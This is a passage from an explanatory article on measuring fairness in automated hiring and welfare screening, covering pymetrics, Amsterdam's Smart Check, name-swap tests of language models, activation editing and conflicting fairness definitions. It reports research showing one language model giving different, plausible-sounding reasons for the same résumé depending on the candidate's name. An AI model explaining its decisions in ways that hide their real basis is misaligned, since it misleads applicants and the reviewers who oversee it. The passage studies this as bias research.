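Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups when there is none within each job. Suppose one job selects 70% of applicants from each group and another selects 30%. If 800 of 1,000 people in group A apply for the first job, 800 of 1,000 in group B apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 62% for A and 38% for B, a ratio of 0.61.

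Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing each position separately because the US guidelines are meant to detect discrimination by a single employer in a particular job. pymetrics also instructed its staff to repeat the calculation for every combination of position and location, according to a company guide quoted by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published reassuring results from released models, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, they reported only aggregate figures. The official guidance for New York City's audit law also appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers.

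Even a per-position test can miss that the same people are being rejected by every employer that uses a vendor. pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so a poor session counts against an applicant at every pymetrics client they apply to in that period. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%.

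### Why a model could pass and a position fail

Bommasani and colleagues did not compare each pymetrics model's score before release with its results afterwards, so the records do not establish that debiasing worked in the test and failed in use. Other explanations also fit the evidence.

The test players may have differed from the applicants. Groups that scored alike in a general pool of past players may score differently among, for example, the software developers who apply to one bank. Employers also advertise in different places and attract different people, so the same model's gap between groups could vary from one vacancy to the next. Pooling could also have hidden gaps among the test players, if a model favoured a group in some countries or occupations and disadvantaged it in others.

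The cut-off may also have changed. pymetrics tested its models at percentiles of the score, while Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5. They describe the score as a probability in one place and a percentile in another. If it is a percentile, 0.5 matches one of the two cut-offs pymetrics tested, and a changed cut-off becomes a much weaker explanation. Some employers customised their models or used other score bands. An employer that interviewed only "highly recommended" applicants would probably have seen lower ratios than those in the table.

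The records also don't show whether debiasing helped, because they don't include results from the same models without it, and those gaps might have been much wider. Human recruiters are not a neutral baseline either. Bommasani and colleagues cite a large experiment with fictitious applications that found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure and the 10.6% come from different jobs and different tests, so comparing them cannot show whether the software is better or worse than the recruiters.

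The study has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it cannot test equal opportunity or show whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not by itself prove that an employer acted illegally.

Race is missing for 59.8% of applicants. pymetrics had told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The difference may arise because employers decide whether the company can ask. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so the 82 positions are 10.6% of the 772 analysed but 4.7% of all 1,746. They expect that they have undercounted the affected positions and people, and they probably have. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from those who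 don't.

Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for comment for its article *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Pymetrics has had a new owner since August 2022, and it may have replaced some of the models in the records after its yearly tests.

### Amsterdam's model for welfare applications

Amsterdam provides a more direct test, because the city measured the same debiased model on past applications and then on new ones. The model, called Smart Check, labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. A positive label, meaning worth investigating, is bad for the applicant, because investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings or visit their home. A false positive means that the city investigates someone without good reason.

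The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its documentation, and city staff ran the newsroom's tests on data that privacy law barred the city from sharing. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) reports the results. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and ethnic background, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

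The city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city also acknowledged that these labels depended on subjective judgement. The training data therefore had an unrealistic base rate and labels that might carry the staff's own bias, both of which are known weaknesses of research datasets.

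To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

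How unfair the model looked depended on the definition. The table gives the published figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
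| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The fairness definitions conflict because the recorded base rates differ. In these data, 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the others (the second row divided by the third).

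The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which corresponds to predictive parity, as too focused on the model's efficiency.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The city debiased the model by reweighting its training data. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality among the cases worth investigating, and to people with a non-Western nationality among the rest. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share on the past applications.

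The improvement came with a substantially larger gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city tried to correct only for nationality.

Still, the city was satisfied with the model. It treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the model in its public register of algorithms. The city then piloted the model on all incoming applications for about three months in 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the register). An employee checked every flagged application before a full investigation began, and another employee made the final decision about benefits.

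The table compares who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, measured by false positive share.

| Comparison | Original model, past applications | Reweighted model, past applications | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as likely | Western and non-Western almost equal | Dutch |
| Gender | – | Not corrected | Women, by 22% |

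The bias by nationality had reversed. Lighthouse Reports describes the false positive share as substantially higher for Dutch applicants than for immigrants. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified, but the number rose and the share hardly changed.

The model was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so it flagged too many people when it was used on a population where few were. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the extra investigations.

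The lower base rate is a less convincing explanation for the reversal. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who need no investigation. If reweighting had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, the base rates implied by the earlier table would put the false positive rates at about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates held in the pilot and only 10% of each group were worth investigating, the false positive shares would be 25% and 33%. Non-Dutch applicants would still be wrongly flagged more often, so something else must have changed.

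The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways that affected the model's errors. The employees checking the flags may also have applied a different standard, which would affect the results because a flag counted as a false positive when an employee disagreed with the model. Reweighting may have overcorrected, as resampling appeared to do in the age discrimination data, though the near-equal result on past applications counts against this. Chance could also have contributed, since the pilot was short, and it is hard to rule out because Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for its group comparisons.

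The pilot results also call for caution because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. In addition, city staff could not exactly reproduce their original split of the data, and the figures they supplied for the reweighted model differed somewhat from the city's own bias report. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same. Still, the pilot is stronger evidence about deployment than the test on past applications, in which the nationality gap had appeared almost gone.

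The pilot's manager recalled being proud of the system and its potential to remove bias, while a critic saw fundamental problems in using it on real people at all, according to an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. A council of welfare recipients had also sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, and the city's register now lists Smart Check as no longer in use.

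## Language models that pass simple tests and fail realistic ones

Employers can also give applications to a general-purpose language model and ask it whom to interview. Researchers mostly test these models on invented or altered applications. Several models have done well on simple versions of these tests but favoured one group when the prompt was more like one an employer would write.

### What a name-swapping test measures

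A name-swapping test applies the design of an audit study to a model. The tester submits the same résumé twice, changes only the name or another signal of race or gender, and compares the decisions:

gap = P(yes | white-sounding name) − P(yes | Black-sounding name)

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of candidates, each with one white-sounding and one Black-sounding name. Only the candidate with the white-sounding name got an interview in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name did in 443. Pairs in which both candidates got the same decision don't affect the gap in interview rates, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

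Because the two applications are identical, the test needs no record of who is qualified. However, the gap is a net figure, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs (15%), but its gap was only 3 points, in favour of Black-sounding names.

A more serious limitation is that the test covers only the signal the tester changes. A tool like the one in the earlier example, which often rejects people with career breaks, puts group B at a disadvantage if such breaks are more common in that group, even though swapping names would never change a decision.

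Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, compared the test with the impact ratio. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for Texas teaching jobs on a scale of 1 to 5, using their résumés and interview transcripts. When only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the gaps could have come from the model favouring a group or from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

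The researchers then swapped names, pronouns and colleges in the same applications and tested eight models. Most models rated women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than white ones, which is evidence of bias because the qualifications were identical.

When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and language models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text. Yet a model that never sees a name would automatically pass a name-swapping test.

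### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

Earlier researchers found that a few sentences telling a model not to discriminate could almost close the gap in name-swapping tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked whether such instructions still work when the prompt contains more of the details an employer would include.

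They used short invented scenarios and 111 real résumés from IT workers. They wrote four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and averaged the results over all four. In the simple setting, the instructions kept the race gap to about 2 points or less in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

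The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It came back when the prompt also described the job as highly competitive and told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points across all settings, and 15 for some individual instructions.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gap was about as large after they deleted that language. The gap favoured the same groups when they used details from General Motors and Palantir.

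Stricter selection may explain part of the increase. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting, which leaves little room for a gap, but only 40% in the realistic one. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the same slight preference produces a gap nearly twice as large at a 40% acceptance rate as at 87%. Mistral's gap grew more than fivefold, so the added details probably strengthened the preference itself.

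The realistic prompts were still very different from a real hiring process. Most lacked a detailed job description, and nobody was applying for a job. All the prompts contained an anti-bias instruction, so the gaps measure the bias that remained, not how much the instructions removed.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. For one, from an IT specialist with a long military career, the model gave two explanations that each look reasonable on their own. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, it described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, citing the military background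 and lack of modern technology experience.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a signal of race other than names. They used anonymised résumés and added a line about membership in a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly similar standing. The four open-weight models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. In this test and one that combined the General Motors details with the "top 10%" rule, gaps reached 7.6 points. A college also signals prestige and region, so the added line does not signal race alone.

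A prompt can instead ask for a particular result, such as predicting a high income equally often for women and men. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise such instructions over 100 rounds. The instructions brought selection rates closer together on Adult, German Credit and newer census data. But the researchers chose the best prompts by measuring demographic parity on the test set, so some of the gain may not carry over to new people. Such instructions may also make a model do worse on a name-swapping test, because they tell it to take gender into account.

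### Editing activations instead of prompts

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the models' activations. The simplest edit, described in the first section, deletes the part of an activation that lies along a direction associated with race or gender. In early trials this severely damaged the Gemma-3 models from Google, so the researchers moved that part to a neutral midpoint instead. They did the following at every layer of the model:

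1. They ran invented texts about people of different races through the model and averaged the activations for each group, giving r₁ for texts about white people and r₂ for texts about Black people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u that tracks race.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
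4. When the model read a new application, they replaced each activation h with h − (h·u − b)u.

They treated gender the same way. Suppose the group averages lie at 7 and 3 along the direction for race. The midpoint is 5, so the edit moves activations at 8 and 2 to 5 and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Deleting the direction would move both to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces.

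The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every realistic setting, and usually below 1. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in synthetic texts, yet the edit worked on real résumés, with different companies' details and with the "top 10%" rule. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, which suggests that the college gap was at least partly about race.

Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2, by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma-3 model, and by 3.7 points for the smaller one.

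The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In the realistic setting, the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%, and Mistral's fell from 40% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of Gemma-3's 13-point rise. Closing a 12-point race gap by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. The edit therefore seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would have to readjust its standard.

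The method also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses a commercial model through its developer's website or programming interface usually can't apply it.

### An edit that did not carry over

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports much less success with transfer. Nguyen and Tan gave fictional university and job applications to two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, using names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or white applicant. Their bias score measures how much the decision on the same profile varies across the four races. It is 0 if the decision never changes and 50 if every profile succeeds for two races and fails for the other two.

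Anti-bias instructions failed even in these simple settings. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Other instructions lowered the score to 0, but only because the model then rejected every applicant, so a developer who checked only the score would have recorded a complete success.

The researchers then searched Gemma's activations for directions that encoded the applicant's race. They replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average for all races. The table shows the results when they found the directions in the admissions task and used them elsewhere.

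| Where they applied the edit | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original prompt | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5 points |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

The edit developed for admissions also worked for hiring. With the bulleted-list prompt, it lowered the bias score mainly by making the model reject nearly everyone. That prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20% instead of 1%, so the format may not have been the only cause. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing all the activations in the layer with their average worked about as well as the edit, so targeting the directions for race added little.

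Changing the wording of the prompt reversed Gemma's bias. Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with white-sounding names and 50% of those with Black-sounding names. When the prompt stated race instead, the model accepted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants.

The two teams' results may differ because Karvonen and Marks used much larger models, or because they edited every layer at every position in the text, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last position. Nguyen and Tan also changed 500 directions at once instead of one for each trait. Neither team's experiments show which of these differences explains the results, so a developer can't tell without testing whether an edit will still work when the prompt changes.

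A model can also pass a name-swapping test while still representing race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that models assessing mortgage applications treated matched applicants equally, but their activations still contained information about race. Amplifying that information could change the models' decisions. A new prompt or further training might expose this weakness, but the finding does not show discrimination in ordinary use.

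### Newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, was also the only one that favoured white-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant racial gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

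Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal comes from a single older model. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants for teaching jobs, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found with entry-level jobs. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task as much as on the model's age.

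Gao and colleagues also used one short prompt throughout, which gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-5.4-mini's good result therefore comes from a simple setting, and such results did not hold in realistic settings for the models Karvonen and Marks tested.

*Minimal But Conditional*, a preprint from July 2026, offers the best evidence that a reassuring result can hold up. It tested three current models and first confirmed that they could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, since a model that ignores the résumé would also show no bias. It then tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, relaxing the prompt and adding language about cultural fit. Bias by race and gender remained very small.

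The exceptions were that the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status, and that a modest preference for candidates who seemed more experienced appeared when the prompt was casual. The preprint concludes that fairness on a clean benchmark doesn't guarantee fairness in deployment, because whether bias appears can depend on the prompt. Its results on race and gender are more encouraging than that conclusion. They may differ from those of Karvonen and Marks because the models were newer or the added details were different.

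Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's preferences changed little when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. Results from one prompt were therefore similar to results from the others, but the anti-discrimination instruction did little to reduce the bias.

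Bias can also depend on whether a model compares candidates or rates them separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models compared a man's CV with a woman's, and the researchers swapped the genders between the two. According to Rozado's (2026) summary, the models chose the female name more often in these pairs but came closer to parity when they rated each CV separately. A forced choice can expose a slight preference that separate ratings hide. For example, a model may rate two candidates 8 out of 10, but it has to break the tie if it must choose one.

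Allowing the model not to choose is not a reliable solution. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models often failed to abstain when candidates were equally qualified, and that they selected demographic groups at different rates. Employers also use models for tasks that involve no yes-or-no decision, such as summarizing résumés. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found meaningful differences between groups in these summaries.

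### Question-style benchmarks and realistic tasks

Many bias benchmarks consist of short questions designed to elicit a stereotype and don't involve decisions about people. Developers often cite the scores when they release a model. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, called these benchmarks "trick tests" and checked whether they predict bias in ordinary writing tasks.

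One simple test gave models a sentence about a physician and a secretary and asked which one "he" or "she" referred to. Another measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. The researchers then counted how often the person was male or female.

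Choosing the least biased model by the simple tests worked no better than choosing at random. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one had the least bias on all three simple measures. When Lum and colleagues applied the same measures to the three writing tasks, the middle model was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons. A random choice would be right in three on average.

The study makes only nine comparisons among three models, all from 2023, and covers only gender and occupation. The writing tasks also gave conflicting results, which is a problem for replacing trick tests with a single realistic benchmark, because a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced language exercises.

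Even two simple tests of the same stereotype can give conflicting results. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared models before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Aligned models almost never agreed with openly biased statements, such as one linking Black people with guns. But in word-association tests, they made the stereotyped link nearly every time, more often than before alignment. These associations don't show that a model would reject a Black applicant, and most of the hiring tests above found preferences in the other direction.

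Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that such contradictions are the main reason fairness research on generative models makes so little progress. In their view, researchers can't tell whether a debiasing method works when each team uses its own prompts, settings and scoring rules.

To illustrate this, they had one model, Qwen2.5-7B, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text. They counted how often the text contained words associated with stereotypes and flagged any group with a rate above 5%. When the model continued a story, all four groups exceeded the limit, and the highest rate was 23%. When it wrote a personnel memo, no group did, and the highest rate was 4%. An auditor who used only one kind of text could therefore have flagged all four groups or none, depending on which kind they chose.

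The example is better evidence of how much the prompt matters than of unequal treatment. The 5% rule measures how often stereotypes appear, not how much groups differ, and the four groups looked nearly identical when the researchers combined all the texts.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a model is fair should publish a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, settings, groups and scoring method, and how they counted refusals. They acknowledge that a developer could still pick flattering prompts. They also discuss the opposing view that biased training data and poor decisions about deployment are the real problem, and reply that without a sound test, nobody can tell whether better data helped. Nguyen and Tan's work supports both sides, because a better test showed that their edit failed on other prompts but didn't supply one that worked.

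### People who act on a model's recommendation

Employers often have a person review the model's recommendations, in the hope that the reviewer will correct any bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. (This team is separate from the one that audited pymetrics.)

Participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one racial group over the other.

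Each participant first chose without help, then saw simulated AI recommendations in three more rounds. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased (based on how real language models ranked similar résumés), or severely biased (recommending only one group). The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Probability that participants favoured white candidates |
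|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant preference. They reproduced moderate bias in AI recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Choices for low-status jobs also largely followed the recommendations.

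Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Their choices were up to 13 percentage points less in line with stereotypes than other participants' choices. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons were, so this is weak evidence that taking such a test reduces bias.

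The experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. The four main candidates were equally good by design, participants had little time, and nobody's career depended on the choice. The researchers excluded about a third of the rounds, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations. Professional recruiters who know the job might defer to the AI less. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, employees who checked individual cases overruled many of the model's flags.

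But the cases in which a name changes a model's decision are likely to be close ones, where a reviewer has little reason to disagree. The recommendation may also come with a plausible explanation that never mentions race or gender, like those for Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. A reviewer who sees one application at a time cannot know that the same résumé under another name would have led to a different result.

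## Choosing which fairness definition to test

A tester with realistic data still has to decide what to measure. The debiased screening tool in the first section met all four fairness definitions, but only because half of each group was qualified. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, a tool that makes mistakes can't meet all four definitions, so somebody has to decide which one matters most.

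### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, captures the conflict in one equation. Suppose a share p of a group is qualified. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the qualified share of the people selected. As shares of the whole group, the qualified people selected make up p × TPR and the unqualified people selected make up (1 − p) × FPR. Among those selected, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified people for every qualified one, so

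(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and the tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both. The tool then selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from group A, and 240 qualified and 60 unqualified people from group B. The false positive rate is 100/500 = 0.20 in group A and 60/700 = 0.086 in group B. The impact ratio is 300/500 = 0.60.

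The equation explains a well-known dispute about COMPAS, where a positive label means "high risk". ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that defendants labelled high risk reoffended about equally often in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. Recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so equal PPVs made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable. If TPRs were also equal, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

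Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They asked for three things:

- calibration, which means that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% turn out positive in each group
- the same average score in both groups for people who turn out positive
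- the same average score in both groups for people who turn out negative

Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

For group A this is 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and for group B it is 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions, so perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judgement.

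### How much room a tolerance leaves

Few organisations need exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Possibility of Fairness* that, if a small gap is acceptable, the impossibility results matter less in practice than many researchers assume.

They first considered gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If γ is the largest acceptable gap and d is the difference in base rates, the share of all possible combinations of error rates that can satisfy the three limits is

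4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a tolerance of 0.05 and base rates that differ by 0.2, the share is 0.75. The problem is harder with positive predictive value in place of accuracy, and has no such simple formula. A computer search still found many solutions when base rates differed by less than 0.2, especially when both were near 0.5.

Bell and colleagues then took 32 combinations of outcome and protected trait from five real datasets. In 29 of them, they found a set of people whose selection would keep all three gaps small. One of the three exceptions concerned a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

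However, the search used the true outcomes to decide whom to select. It shows that a fair selection exists, but a model has to find one using only the data available about each person. The researchers acknowledge that finding a model that can do this is a separate problem.

In the screening example, a tolerance of five percentage points allows similar TPRs, FPRs and PPVs across groups only if the tool is accurate enough. If the tool has a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.20 and a PPV of 0.80 in group A, the best permitted rates in group B are a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15. These give a PPV of only 0.71, which is outside the tolerance. If the tool instead had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in group A, then rates of 0.95 and 0.05 in group B would give PPVs of 0.90 and 0.89. A more accurate tool therefore makes it easier to keep all three gaps within the tolerance, as Bell and colleagues also found.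 Even then, the impact ratio would be 0.64, because none of the three measures concerns selection rates. An employer that also cares about selection rates still has to choose which measures to prioritize.

### Demographic parity

The main practical argument for demographic parity is that wrong labels don't affect it. Chouldechova thinks the definition suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

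The main objection to the impact ratio is that it can penalise an accurate tool. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, a tool that selects exactly the qualified people has an impact ratio of 0.60. To reach 1.0, it would have to select unqualified people from group B or reject qualified people from group A. Hinnefeld and colleagues found the impact ratio particularly unsuitable when true base rates differ.

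Hiring specialists also disagree about which fairness definition to use. Raghavan and colleagues note that the American Psychological Association, in its principles for selecting personnel, tells testers to check whether scores systematically over- or underpredict a group's performance, but explicitly rejects the view that fairness requires equal outcomes. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls the four-fifths rule a crude test that often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

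One compromise is to compare selection rates only among similar people, such as applicants with the same professional licence. This can change the conclusion. Hinnefeld and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where overall figures suggested bias against women but figures within departments suggested the opposite, because women applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates. Comparing only similar people can also hide discrimination, for example if group B has had less chance to obtain the licence.

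### Equal opportunity and false positive parity

Equal opportunity and false positive parity both measure how often the tool is wrong about people with a given true outcome. Hellman (2020) defends such measures in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that fairness concerns how we treat people, whereas predictive parity concerns what we should believe about them.

In one of Hellman's examples, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The evidence is the same in both, but wrongly convicting someone of a crime is a much more serious mistake than wrongly finding them liable. The right decision therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is, as well as on how likely the prediction is to be right.

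When the main harm is a wrongful refusal, this reasoning favours equal opportunity. A qualified applicant loses much more by being denied an interview than an unqualified one loses by getting one. The same applies when a school uses a model to offer tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, because the worst mistake is to miss a pupil who needs it.

When being flagged is the harm, false positive parity is the better fit. Chouldechova shows that if every flagged person suffers the same penalty, then among people who did nothing wrong

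difference in average penalty = penalty × difference in false positive rates

In Amsterdam, the original welfare model's false positive rate was 18 percentage points higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. If an investigation took ten hours of an applicant's time, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would have lost 1.8 hours more on average than Dutch applicants who needed none.

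Equal opportunity and false positive parity are each incomplete on their own, because a tool can satisfy the first by selecting everyone and the second by flagging nobody. Equalized odds covers both false negatives and false positives but is harder to meet.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) objects that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the tool treats people. For example, a fraud check that gives everyone an accurate probability of fraud and flags anyone above 40% can still have different error rates for two groups if risk is spread differently within them.

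| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk people | 500 with a 10% chance of fraud | 750 with a 20% chance |
| Higher-risk people | 500 with a 50% chance | 250 with a 60% chance |
| Share who commit fraud | 30% | 30% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 14% |
| Share of those flagged who committed fraud | 50% | 60% |

The check fails all four fairness definitions even though the base rates are equal, the probabilities are accurate and the cutoff is the same for everyone. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. It arises because error rates average over everyone above or below the cutoff, while discrimination usually means applying a different standard to people close to it.

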